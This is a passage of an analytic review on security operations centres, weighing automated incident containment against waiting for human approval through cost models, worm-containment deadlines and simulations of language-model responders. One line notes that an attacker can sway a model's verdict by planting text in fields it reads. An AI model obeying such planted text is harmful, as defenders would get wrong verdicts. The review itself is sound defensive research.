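Here s is the software's current level of autonomy and t is the time. The levels run from only proposing actions, through taking reversible actions such as quarantining a machine, to taking high-impact actions that someone authorised beforehand. There is also a halted state. Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from logs of acknowledgements, the availability of the override channels, and confirmation that someone is on call.

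For audits, the paper uses override latency at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of overrides happen. A deployment passes if that time is at most τ and two people approved each of the highest-impact actions. If the log includes unanswered requests, the latency condition is almost the same as requiring P_int to be at least 0.95. In the ten-request example, P_int for a limit of 29 minutes is about 0.8 overall. In the version with slow nights, it is 1 by day and 0 at night, which is a good reason to make P_int depend on t.

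Kang and colleagues let the operator choose τ. The operator could base it on breakout data, since the time left for a person is T − A − I − E, or 13 minutes in the hypothetical case. This method works for approval, which comes before the action. An override stops an action the software is already allowed to take, so its deadline depends on how fast a wrongful isolation does damage. A SOC that uses both approvals and overrides needs a separate time limit and log for each.

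Estimating the 95th percentile also takes more data than many organisations have. If waits are independent, a sample of ten requests has a 40% chance of including at least one from the slowest 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 requests, which a company that seeks approval twice a month would need about two and a half years to collect. Kang and colleagues also count records of override drills as evidence, which would help if some of the drills were unannounced and held in the middle of the night.

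Two invented failures show how the audit would work. In one, the software detects bulk file renaming on an important server, mistakes an approved migration for ransomware, and isolates the server, which takes down a customer-facing service. The deployment passes the override-latency check but fails because nobody had entered the migration in the software. In the other, clock drift after maintenance causes a burst of failed log-ins, and the software revokes credentials across the whole organisation. The human check fails because the software alerted a person only after it had acted.

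The passes and failures follow from the scenarios' assumptions. Kang and colleagues report no measurements from a working SOC and say the thresholds still need calibration against real telemetry and drills. *SecODD* therefore offers a sensible way to record human delay but does not estimate how long that delay is.

### Where the delay arises

Two recent works make claims about the length of the human delay. In one, on MalwareTech, Hutchins writes that the worst delay comes after the SOC raises the alarm, that the ransomware often goes off during that delay, and that getting from alert to completed remediation can take days. He says stolen credentials often stay active because locking them might disrupt the people or systems that use them. Hutchins has more than a decade of experience in threat intelligence, but he gives no timings for any of these stages.

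*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) states that human decisions and approval workflows "typically dominate" total response time, but gives no source or measurement for this. The researchers timed the language models, which took between 17 seconds and just over six minutes on average to analyse a malware incident. They also used logs from an exercise in which live defenders revoked a certificate, reset passwords and kept the attackers from taking over an industrial control system. The paper compares the defenders' actions with the models' recommendations, but doesn't report how long the defenders took to decide on those actions.

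The claim could well be true, and it will become truer as AI speeds up investigation, even if approvers don't slow down. If investigation takes 40 minutes and approval takes ten minutes, approval is 20% of the combined time. If AI cuts the investigation to two minutes, the same ten-minute approval is 83%.

Other researchers have timed the stages before and after the human decision. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that recommends responses to analysts. The median time from the first warning to a recommendation on the screen is 6.33 seconds, and about 60% of that, or 3.8 seconds, is spent on a language model writing an explanation for the analyst. The measurement ends when the recommendation appears, so it excludes the time the analyst takes to respond. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) describes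 a loop with no person in it that completes containment in 15 seconds under realistic network and hardware conditions, including six seconds for the containment action.

The nearest thing to field data comes from an older paper, *How Good is Your Data?* (2019), which found 52 records from one incident response team that gave a response time. This was the time from the first report of an incident to the first action to limit it. It ranged from 2 to 325 minutes, with a mean of 56.3.

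| Source | From | To | Time | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SENTINEL-RL* | First warning | Recommendation on screen | 6.33 seconds, median | Not yet started |
| Cadet and colleagues | Start of model analysis | Finished report | 17 seconds to 6.3 minutes, means by model | Not included |
| *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* | Event | Containment | 15 seconds | None in the loop |
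| *How Good is Your Data?* | First report | First action | 56.3 minutes, mean | Included if required, but not separated |

The 52 records set an upper limit on approval latency. If each first action needed approval after the report, that approval took at most 56.3 minutes on average and at most two minutes in the fastest case. Approval could also have been almost instant in every case, with investigation taking up nearly all of the time. A mean of 56.3 minutes is too slow for a 29-minute breakout, but it doesn't show that approval caused the delay.

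Researchers often have practical reasons for leaving this stage out. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, excludes carrying out containment and recovery because the work varies by site, involves teams outside the SOC and can take weeks. Researchers who need a figure for human review may have to assume one, as in the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) identified a significant gap in the literature on how people make decisions during incident response.

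No known dataset or survey times approval separately from investigation and execution. One may exist, and the request and decision times needed to build one are very probably in the logs of organisations whose software already holds containment actions for sign-off. Until someone publishes those times, the third premise rests on experience and plausible assertion. An individual SOC can already calculate P for its own checkpoint from the request and decision timestamps.

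## Models of when to wait for a person

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that an attacker who breaks out does more harm than a wrongful containment. But when an alert arrives, nobody knows which harm is at stake. The alert may be false, the intruder may not break out during the wait, and the person asked for approval may give the wrong answer. An expected-cost calculation can account for these uncertainties and show when a checkpoint is worth the delay.

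### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from a real attack, L the loss if the attacker breaks out, and C the cost of wrongful containment. The reviewer approves containment for a share s of real attacks and rejects it for a share r of false alarms. F(d) is the chance that the attacker breaks out during an approval delay of d minutes.

Software that acts immediately stops every real attack, but each false alarm costs C, so the expected cost per alert is (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that an alert is real.

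Asking first can go wrong in three ways:

- The reviewer approves containment of a real attack, but the intruder breaks out during the wait. The expected cost is pLsF(d).
- The reviewer rejects containment of a real attack, which costs pL(1 − s).
- The reviewer approves containment for a false alarm, which costs (1 − p)(1 − r)C.

Asking is cheaper when these three add up to less than (1 − p)C. Moving the third term to the other side gives

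pL[sF(d) + 1 − s] < (1 − p)rC.

The left side is the expected loss from attacks that succeed because of the wait or a wrong rejection. The right side is the expected saving from the false alarms the reviewer catches.

As an illustration, suppose L is $1,000,000, s is 0.95 and r is 0.9, and breakout times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average, so that F(d) = 1 − e^(−d/29). Suppose also that 10 of every 100 alerts about laptops are real and that a wrongful isolation costs $20,000. Only the 29-minute mean comes from measurements.

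- Acting at once costs 90 × $20,000, or $1.8 million.
- With a reviewer who takes 15 minutes, about 4.3 of the 10 attacks succeed. Together with nine wrongful isolations, they cost about $4.5 million.
- With a reviewer who takes two minutes, about 1.1 attacks succeed, and the total is $1.3 million.

Here, a reviewer is worth having if they take two minutes but not if they take 15. The table gives the value of p above which acting at once is cheaper than waiting, for a mistake that costs $20,000 and for one that costs $500,000, such as isolating an important server.

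| Approval latency | Chance of breakout during the wait | Act at once above, $20,000 mistake | Act at once above, $500,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 90% |
| 2 minutes | 7% | 14% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 4% | 51% |
| 60 minutes | 87% | 2% | 34% |

Faster approval therefore widens the range in which a checkpoint is worth having. A SOC that cuts its approval latency from 15 minutes to two should have a person review some laptop alerts that it was previously right to automate. But even an instant review isn't worthwhile for a laptop once p exceeds 26%, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses one real attack in 20.

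The SOC can also do nothing, at an expected cost of pL. Asking a reviewer who takes 15 minutes is better than doing nothing only if p is above about 0.4% for the laptop and 8% for the server. Below 8%, the reviewer's mistaken approvals of server isolation cost more than the attacks the reviewer stops would have.

A real approver's delay, d, varies between requests. Averaging F(d) over the ten requests in the earlier log gives a 33% chance of breakout, the same as a constant wait of about 11.5 minutes. The median wait of 5.5 minutes gives only 17%. The two slowest requests account for about 60% of the expected breakouts, so a SOC that puts its median wait into the inequality will underestimate the breakout risk from waiting for approval.

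The thresholds also depend on the assumption that breakout times are exponentially distributed, which implies that an intruder who hasn't broken out yet is no closer to doing so than when he arrived. If every intruder instead took exactly 29 minutes, and 13 minutes remained when the analyst asked for approval, a two-minute approver would always be in time and a 15-minute approver would always be late. The laptop threshold would then be 26% with the two-minute approver and just under 2% with the 15-minute one.

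### Rare attacks and false alarms

The probability p is easy to overestimate because people tend to read "99% accurate" as meaning that 99% of alerts are real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the error with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick.

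For intrusion detection, he imagines a site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and faces two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Counting every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A detector that catches both but raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alerts are real. For two-thirds of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 100,000.

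Catching more intrusions barely raises p. At the one-in-100,000 rate, p is still 58% when a detector finds 70% of intrusions instead of all of them.

With these values of p, the illustrative costs lead to different decisions.

| False alarms a day, with two real alerts | p | Laptop, $20,000 mistake | Server, $500,000 mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Act at once | Ask if approval takes 2 minutes; act at once if it takes 15 |
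| 10 | 17% | Act at once | Ask |
| 100 | 2% | Ask | Do neither on this alert alone |

No site of that size would survive two intrusions a day that cost a million dollars each, and most attempts would cost far less. The value of p depends on the type of alert, and a SOC can estimate it from the share of past alerts of that type that were real. Hutchins would let alerts for credential dumping trigger an immediate quarantine. If they are as rarely false as he says, they belong near the top of the table.

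When p is too low for action, the defender can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives an optimal waiting time between an intrusion signal and the response. The full solution is hard to implement, so the paper offers a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than several policies common in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which presumably act after a fixed number of signals. The defender chooses the delay in this model, whereas approval latency depends on when the approver responds.

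### What the inequality leaves out

If most of the $1,000,000 loss comes from encryption rather than breakout itself, and the intruder needs 20 hours on average to reach it, as in Huntress' cases, a 15-minute wait rarely matters. Replacing the 29-minute mean with 20 hours raises the laptop threshold from 4% to 23%. This somewhat overstates the case for waiting for the reviewer, because after breakout the defenders have to find and isolate more than one machine. If the intruder only wants data from the first machine, F(d) should describe the time to theft instead.

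Containment can also fail, for instance when the intruder holds credentials that still work from another machine, as in Lim's account. If isolation stops only half of the intruders it reaches in time, L in the inequality falls by half, because the other half of the loss occurs whether or not anyone waits. The 15-minute laptop threshold then rises from 4% to 8%. Weak containment is therefore a reason to require better evidence before disrupting someone's work, and probably a stronger reason to lock the credentials as well.

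Reviewers tire, so s and r depend on how many false alarms they see. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection and turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its alerts are false. When only 2% of alerts are real, he writes, nobody will care when the alarm goes off. He also repeats old advice to burglars to attack an alarmed building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

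A tired reviewer may answer faster, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. If he takes two minutes but rejects containment for half of all real attacks, the laptop threshold is about 3%, lower than the 4% for a careful reviewer who takes 15 minutes. If he approves every request, r is zero, and asking him is never better than acting at once.

The last simplification is the fixed cost C. The harm from isolating a server usually grows until someone reconnects it, so the organisation can reduce C by restoring machines faster. It can also isolate the machine first and ask the reviewer afterwards. Let c be the cost per minute of isolating a legitimate machine. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes either way, isolating before the review is cheaper than waiting with the machine connected when

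pLsF(d) > (1 − p)rcd.

If a server's downtime costs $5,000 a minute, or $500,000 for a 100-minute outage, isolating first costs less than asking first when p is above 15% with a 15-minute reviewer, or 12% with a two-minute one. The reviewer's speed makes little difference here because a slower review gives the intruder more time if approval comes first and lengthens the outage if isolation comes first. The 51% threshold for the same server came from comparing prior approval with isolation that nobody would review. Much of the case for asking first about expensive machines therefore depends on how quickly someone can undo a mistaken isolation. If a server corrupts its transactions as soon as it is disconnected, isolating it has a large fixed cost that faster release can't reduce.

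Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, assume that staff can't inspect machines as fast as alarms arrive during an attack by a worm, a program that spreads by itself. In their design, software quarantines any machine that looks suspicious, if possible by blocking only the suspicious type of traffic, and releases it after a fixed time even if nobody has reviewed it. The software can quarantine the machine again if another alarm follows.

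If the software flags a machine at an average rate λ while it is connected, and each quarantine lasts q, the share of such machines in quarantine at any moment is roughly λq/(1 + λq). Suppose the software flags an infected machine after five connected minutes on average and a healthy one after 500. With ten-minute quarantines, about 67% of infected machines and 2% of healthy ones are in quarantine at any moment. With one-hour quarantines, the shares are 92% and 11%.

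The approximation requires the number of infected machines to change little during one quarantine, so it works best for short quarantines and slow worms. Slow inspection is the reason for the design, but the basic calculation has no variable for inspection time, and a quarantine ends only when its timer runs out. Against a human attacker, a quarantine that expired would mostly just delay the attack unless somebody used the extra minutes to inspect the machine.

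### How fast containment has to be against a worm

Research on worms has also produced some of the clearest deadlines for containment. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated the Code-Red worm, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine in the simulation probes ten random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to reach a vulnerable one.

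In the early phase, the infected share i of the vulnerable machines grows exponentially, and growth slows as the worm runs out of victims:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones, about one every 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues assumed a reaction time for the defenders and counted containment as successful if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

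They compared two methods under ideal conditions, where every machine on the internet takes part. In address blacklisting, the other machines ignore traffic from each infected machine once they learn it is infected. This works if the reaction time is under 20 minutes, because a typical infected machine is then cut off before it finds another machine to infect. Content filtering blocks the worm's code wherever it comes from, and defenders have almost two hours to react.

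The blacklisting limit is essentially the same as breakout time. Isolating machines one at a time works only if each isolation comes before the next infection, while a rule that recognises the malware everywhere has to be deployed only once, before the outbreak is large. An approver who takes 40 minutes would be too late to approve individual isolations but could be in time to approve the rule, and would have one request to decide instead of thousands.

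Faster worms leave even less time. If each infected machine sends 1,000 probes a second, content filtering has to start within two minutes. Moore and colleagues conclude that defenders need automatic detection and response. Their reaction time covers detecting the worm, spreading the warning and activating the block, with no separate term for approval. The time a person takes to approve the block would have to fit, with those steps, into the same 20 minutes, two hours or two minutes.

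A more realistic simulation also shows that speed can't make up for gaps in containment. In it, the 100 best-connected networks filter the worm, covering 99.7% of the paths between networks. Against a worm that sends 100 probes a second, this filtering can't keep infections below 18%, even with a reaction time of under a second, because the worm spreads through the remaining paths. Removing an approval step from that system would change very little.

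These limits apply to malware that spreads without anyone directing it. A ransomware crew chooses its next machine and often pauses for hours, so Code-Red's deadlines don't suit a SOC's rules for hands-on intrusions. The SOC could reasonably keep a separate, automatic rule for worms.

### Acting when the evidence is strong enough

In the cost inequality, the defender gets one alert and makes one decision. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender whose evidence accumulates over time. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to stop watching and act, such as when to accept an offer for a house if a better one may come tomorrow.

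In this model, a defender watches a network in steps of 30 seconds. An intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in each step. The defender sees only the numbers of severe alerts, lesser warnings and log-in attempts, and uses them to update the probability that an intrusion is under way. He can then continue or use one of up to three "stops". The first revokes user certificates, the second drops traffic from suspicious addresses, and the third blocks the gateway, which also cuts off every client.

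Hammar and Stadler prove that when one stop is enough, the defender's best strategy is to act as soon as the probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold. They also prove that with several stops, and under a technical condition on the alerts, each further stop requires at least as high a probability as the previous one. This supports graded containment, in which the defender takes the mildest step on modest evidence and shuts the system down only when nearly sure of an intrusion.

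Losses build up with each step, which is more realistic than a single loss at breakout. Each step of normal service gains one point, and each step under an intrusion that one stop would defeat loses a net nine points. Blocking the gateway before any intrusion has started forfeits about 100 points of service on average, since an intrusion begins after about 100 steps. A delay of about 11 steps, or five and a half minutes, against a real intruder would lose as many points as this false alarm. Hammar and Stadler chose these point values, so the comparison describes their example rather than a real company.

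Hammar and Stadler's model has no human delay, so a stop takes effect as soon as the defender chooses it. They ran three kinds of simulated attacker on a replica of the network and recorded the alerts. The novice was easy to distinguish from normal traffic, but the alerts from the experienced attacker and the expert mostly overlapped with it. Defeating the expert also took all three stops, including the gateway block. The most disruptive action was therefore necessary in the cases with the weakest evidence, and this suggests that a reviewer who can check something other than alert counts would be most useful there.

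Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, published in September, express the threshold in dollars. They model the defender and attacker as players in a game and isolate the network when the probability of an attack exceeds

μ* = intervention cost ÷ (chance that the attack succeeds × expected loss).

The figures come from the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. If intervention costs $15 million and has a success probability of 0.739, and the expected loss is $92.58 million, intervention is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 21.9%. At a cost of $45 million, the threshold rises to 65.7%. A single reliable alert raises the probability of an attack from 2% to about 38%, which is enough to justify only the $15 million intervention. A second, independent alert of the same quality would raise it to about 95%.

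How the threshold changes is more useful than its value. The $15 million is the ransom Caesars reportedly paid, which is a poor guide to the cost of isolating a network. Incident reports provide actual costs of wrongful containment. The loss figure is an annual exposure that already seems to include the 0.739 chance of success, so the formula applies that chance twice. The formula also includes the full intervention cost when the attack is real, while the cost inequality counts it only for false alarms. Including it in both cases is probably fairer for a shutdown of the whole company, because everyone's work stops either way.

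Hossain and Calboreanu present their system as an answer to slow manual response, but their model includes no person. In the main simulation, the attack begins at 35 seconds and the software isolates the network at 58 seconds. They conclude that this limits lateral movement compared with a delayed manual response. The simulation tracks a stream of security events and the defender's estimate of the threat. It can't support their conclusion because it includes no intruder moving between machines and no manual response for comparison.

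The software also waits longer when mistakes are expensive, and uses the time to collect more events. It responds after 22 seconds when intervention costs $5 million and after 114 seconds when it costs $35 million. Consulting an approver also adds evidence but delays the response. A SOC could compare consulting an approver with collecting more events by asking which would change its estimate of p more in the next few minutes.

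### When waiting is best even against a certain attack

All of these reasons to wait come from uncertainty. In *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, Kreidl (2025) removes that uncertainty by assuming perfect detectors and finds that waiting can still be the optimal policy.

In Kreidl's model, a system is normal, under attack or in security failure. At each stage, the defender can wait, defend or reset the system. Defending may stop an attack. A reset costs more but returns a system under attack to normal, though it may not work after a security failure. Kreidl compares the long-run average cost per stage.

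Suppose each normal stage has a 50% chance of an attack beginning, and an unresisted attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each stage. Defending always works and costs $70,000, a reset always works and costs $100,000, and being under attack costs nothing. A defender who always resists pays $70,000 every three stages on average, or about $23,000 a stage. A defender who waits for the attack to succeed and then resets pays $100,000 every five stages on average, or $20,000 a stage. Waiting costs less because the attacker returns so soon after each successful defence.

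The result depends heavily on the penalty for failure. In Kreidl's model, this penalty builds up only while the system stays in the failed state, so if a reset always works immediately, the failure itself carries no penalty. That might fit a public web server that the defender can restore from a clean copy, but not the theft of customer records, which a reset can't undo.

The conclusion can reverse when resets are unreliable. If attacks begin in 1% of normal stages and succeed in half of the stages that follow, resetting at the first sign of attack is better than waiting, whatever the costs, unless a reset after failure works at least 98% of the time. Kreidl finds more generally that rare, fast attacks favour early resets. Axelsson treats rare attacks as a reason for caution, but Kreidl's result assumes a perfect detector. Without false alarms, a defender who resets at every alert rarely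 has to reset.

A journal rejected the original version of the paper in 2010, with reviewers calling the main model too simple to have much practical relevance. Kreidl describes the manuscript he posted in 2025 as essentially unreviewed. His main model also has no human delay, because "wait" means leaving the attack alone for a stage, and nobody spends that stage deciding whether to approve a response.

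## Simulations and experiments on automatic and human-approved response

To use the cost inequality, a SOC needs to know how fast and accurate its reviewers are, and how often the software that might replace them is wrong. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a preprint by Jérémy Canale dated November 2026, compares human review with automatic containment on the same simulated attacks. Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks.

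### Three policies, one set of attacks

Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. He planted attacks in the company's logs, such as an intruder using a compromised laptop to reach production systems, or an insider abusing emergency access. He also added harmless activity that resembled these attacks, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage. Software combined weak signals about each person, machine or service into alerts. A language model classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review, and gave a confidence level.

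Canale applied three policies to these verdicts. Under human review, a person looked at every alert. Automatic containment immediately isolated the machine, account or service if the verdict was "malicious" with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and sent everything else to a person. A stricter automatic policy required 95% confidence before isolating anything.

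| | Human review | Automatic, 80% confidence | Automatic, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 | not given |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | not given |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 | not given |
| Automatic actions a day | none | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions a day | not given | 2 | 1.3 |

The scored part of the simulation lasted a day and a half, so the daily rates are based on very few events. The automatic policy took about 24 actions, three of them wrongful, and the stricter policy took about 21, two of them wrongful. A difference of one wrongful isolation is too small to show that the higher threshold helps.

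There is also reason to doubt that a confidence threshold would help. A threshold is useful only if the model is right more often when it states higher confidence. The smaller of Canale's two models stated confidences with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome) of 0.25, the score a model would get by answering 50% every time.

### Why the faster policy contained fewer attacks

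Of the 73 attacks, 34 never raised an alert, so no response policy could have contained them. Human review contained 32 of the other 39. Canale doesn't explain what happened to the remaining seven. Either the attacks or the simulation may have ended before the reviewer got to them.

The automatic policy did worse because it let the model dismiss alerts as well as act on them. Canale doesn't say which of his two models supplied the verdicts, but the counts match the smaller one, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Based on its precision and false-alarm rate, that model left 33 of the 114 alerts open. The policy's daily total of 16 actions and six reviews also comes to 33 over a day and a half. The model closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. The policy contained 17 of the remaining 22. Gemini 4, the larger model, dismissed 12 of the 39,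 so it would probably have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

Most of the saving in analysts' time also came from dismissals. Under the automatic policy, analysts reviewed 70 fewer alerts a day. The software acted on about 16 of these, and the model closed the other 54.

The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show that automation would have contained a given attack 20 minutes sooner. The 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained may have been the ones that raised clear alerts early. A fairer comparison would use only the attacks that both policies contained, or count each uncontained attack as taking longer than any contained one. With the second method, human review has a median somewhere above 28 minutes over the 39 detected attacks, but the automatic policy has no median because it contained fewer than half of them.

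With a deadline of 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average breakout time, human review would have contained at most one fewer attack than the automatic policy. Human review made 16 of its 32 containments within 28.7 minutes, and the automatic policy never contained more than 17 attacks in total. With a longer deadline, human review contains more attacks. With a nine-minute deadline, the automatic policy would have contained about nine, which might well have been more than human review, but Canale doesn't report how many a person would have contained by then.

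It is also odd that automatic containment took 8.9 minutes, because the model answered in about a second and isolation followed at once. Canale describes the experiment without specifying when timing starts, but it probably starts with the first event of the attack, in which case most of the 8.9 minutes was spent waiting for an alert. In a run on the same simulated data, the same model and detection software took a median of 5.9 minutes to detect an attack. An intruder who broke out in four minutes, as in ReliaQuest's fastest case, would usually have done so before containment, even with no person involved in the response.

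### The simulated reviewer

Canale simulated the review delays behind the 28.7-minute median rather than measuring how long people took. He drew each delay from what he calls a working-hours distribution, and gives neither its average nor its spread. A different distribution would give a different median, so it is a coincidence that this one is so close to the average breakout time.

He also doesn't mention reviewer errors or a backlog. A single reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 76 alerts would need almost 13 hours a day.

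Realistic errors would change the comparison in both directions. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that investigate incidents, reports that experienced human analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85% to 90% of true attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. The paper attributes these figures only to "SOC operational data", so they are a rough guide at best.

If Canale's reviewer recognised 85% to 90% of the attacks, human review would contain 27 to 29 instead of 32, still far more than the automatic policy's 17. The reviewer would have to miss almost half of the attacks before the automatic policy contained as many.

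False alarms are a bigger problem for human review. About 41 of the 114 alerts were unrelated to any attack. A reviewer who rejected 70% to 80% of those would approve between 8 and 12 wrongful containments in a day and a half, or roughly five to eight a day. The automatic policy made two. The real number for human review could be lower, because an analyst may want stronger evidence before isolating a machine than before calling an alert suspicious. But the simulation provides no evidence that people would disrupt fewer innocent employees than the software did.

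### Automating isolation but not dismissal

Canale didn't test a policy that isolates machines automatically and leaves every dismissal to a person. Such a policy would probably contain about as many attacks as human review and reach the obvious ones sooner. It would also wrongly isolate two machines a day, as the automatic policy did. Its drawback is that a person would still have to review about 60 alerts a day instead of 76, only a fifth fewer.

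He tested ways of limiting which alerts the model could dismiss, but without the response simulator. One rule let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 dismissed attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

A redesigned detection system did better. It sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and gave the model cleaner evidence about the rest. In three simulated two-day periods, it detected 127 attacks and left only 25 of them to the model's judgement. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25. In three further periods, generated after Canale had finalized the design, the model dismissed four attacks. He concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. This is a reasonable reading of his results, but he did not test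 how many attacks such a policy would contain.

How often a model dismisses real attacks also seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed only 14 of 475 true attacks, but because it was cautious, it also failed to reject 85 of 319 false alarms. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. An attacker can also sway a model's verdict by writing text into the fields the model reads.

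Canale's result comes from one author's single simulated run of an invented company. The company faces about 49 attacks a day, and more than half of its alerts are real, which makes automatic isolation look better. If attacks became rare and harmless activity stayed the same, the policy would still isolate about two innocent people or machines a day, and almost none of its actions would hit an intruder. Axelsson's warning about base rates applies to any attempt to use the figure of two wrongful actions in 16 for a real SOC.

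### Responses in seconds

Other researchers have built systems that respond much faster than 8.9 minutes, but they start the clock later or stop it earlier.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested language-model agents that could block network connections without human approval. The experiment ran an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group 18 times against a small emulated company network. The agent looked for the server from which the intruder controlled infected machines in half of the trials, and for data leaving the network in the other half.

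In 13 of the 18 trials, the agent blocked the right connection 26 to 76 seconds after its first prompt. The attack stayed on one machine and the attacker stole nothing. In the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

Only one of the five failures was a wrong judgement, in which the agent reported that it couldn't confirm any malware. In the other four, the model's final answer lacked the structured report that the software requires before it acts. One model had written eight such reports during its investigation but didn't include one in its final answer. The software can carry out only actions that someone has listed in advance, a form of pre-authorisation, and it does nothing when a report is malformed. In three of these four trials, the model still analysed the suspicious servers in ordinary prose. An analyst could have read the analysis and acted on it,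 but Barbieri and colleagues didn't test passing rejected reports to a person.

The choice of model mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, while the older, smaller GPT-4o mini did so in two of six. Half of the 36 planned runs never reached the agent because the model providers rejected the requests. Two of the model names no longer worked, and a third model didn't accept one of the settings. Barbieri and colleagues sensibly exclude these runs from their results, but in a SOC that relied on such an agent, a retired model name, like a sleeping approver, would stop containment.

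The 26 to 76 seconds start after an alert has fired, so they exclude detection time, and they include no time for human approval. Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, and an agent that blocked every suspicious connection it found would have done very well.

One trial shows how an agent can reduce the harm from a mistake. The company's monitoring traffic and the intruder's control traffic went to the same outside address on different ports. The agent blocked only the intruder's port; blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

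In the three trials where GPT-4o mini was looking for data leaving the network, it never blocked anything, and the whole run took less than four minutes on average. An approver who took five minutes would have been too late. But the emulated attacker never pauses, while the ransomware attacks in Huntress's data took 20 hours on average. So whether a person is fast enough in such an experiment depends mainly on how fast the researchers set the attack to run.

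The abstract of *SENTINEL-RL* describes its 6.3 seconds as a cycle that includes human approval, but the timing stops before the analyst responds. The way the timing starts favors the system just as much. The system raises an alert when one machine makes about 25 log-ins within ten seconds. The test supplied ten events a second, so reaching that threshold took about two and a half seconds regardless of the software's speed. An intruder who logged in to a new machine every few minutes would never trigger the alert, so the timing would never start.

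*SENTINEL-RL* divides its actions by how easily someone can undo them. Reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, run automatically once a second model has checked the evidence. A person must click to approve irreversible steps, which the designers say include disconnecting a machine. Elsewhere in the paper, they require a click for every change to the infrastructure. Under either rule, a person must approve isolating a machine, but the designers didn't measure how long that approval takes.

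In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) describe software that turned an alert into a ranked list of responses in about half a second on an invented network of 50 machines. The software scores each action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its effect on the business. In their example, isolating a finance workstation scored 0.599, and disabling the employee's account scored 0.498. Plans with a high expected impact go to an analyst, but the half-second figure again excludes the analyst's time.

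A model can also cause much of the delay. The planner in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action response plan. With a 29-minute breakout time, that would leave nine minutes for detection, approval and execution together.

| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbieri and colleagues | First prompt, after an alert | First network block | 26 to 76 seconds | None |
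| *SENTINEL-RL* | First of a burst of log-ins | Recommendation on screen | 6.3 seconds, median | Required for isolation, not timed |
| Roy and Singh | Alert arrives | Ranked list of actions | 0.5 seconds | Required for high-impact plans, not timed |
| *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* | Planning starts | Five-action plan | 20 minutes, average | Not included |

### How analysts treat a machine's verdict

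Microsoft ran a randomised trial that offers better evidence about human analysts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts a queue of 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. The analysts had to judge whether each email was malicious or harmless. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent he tested.

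He assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- A control group of 52 worked through the emails in random order, without the agent.
- An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons, with the emails that it judged malicious at the front of the queue.
- A "blind" group of 59 got the queue in that same order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each queue: a malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless and a harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one, and part of their pay depended on speed.

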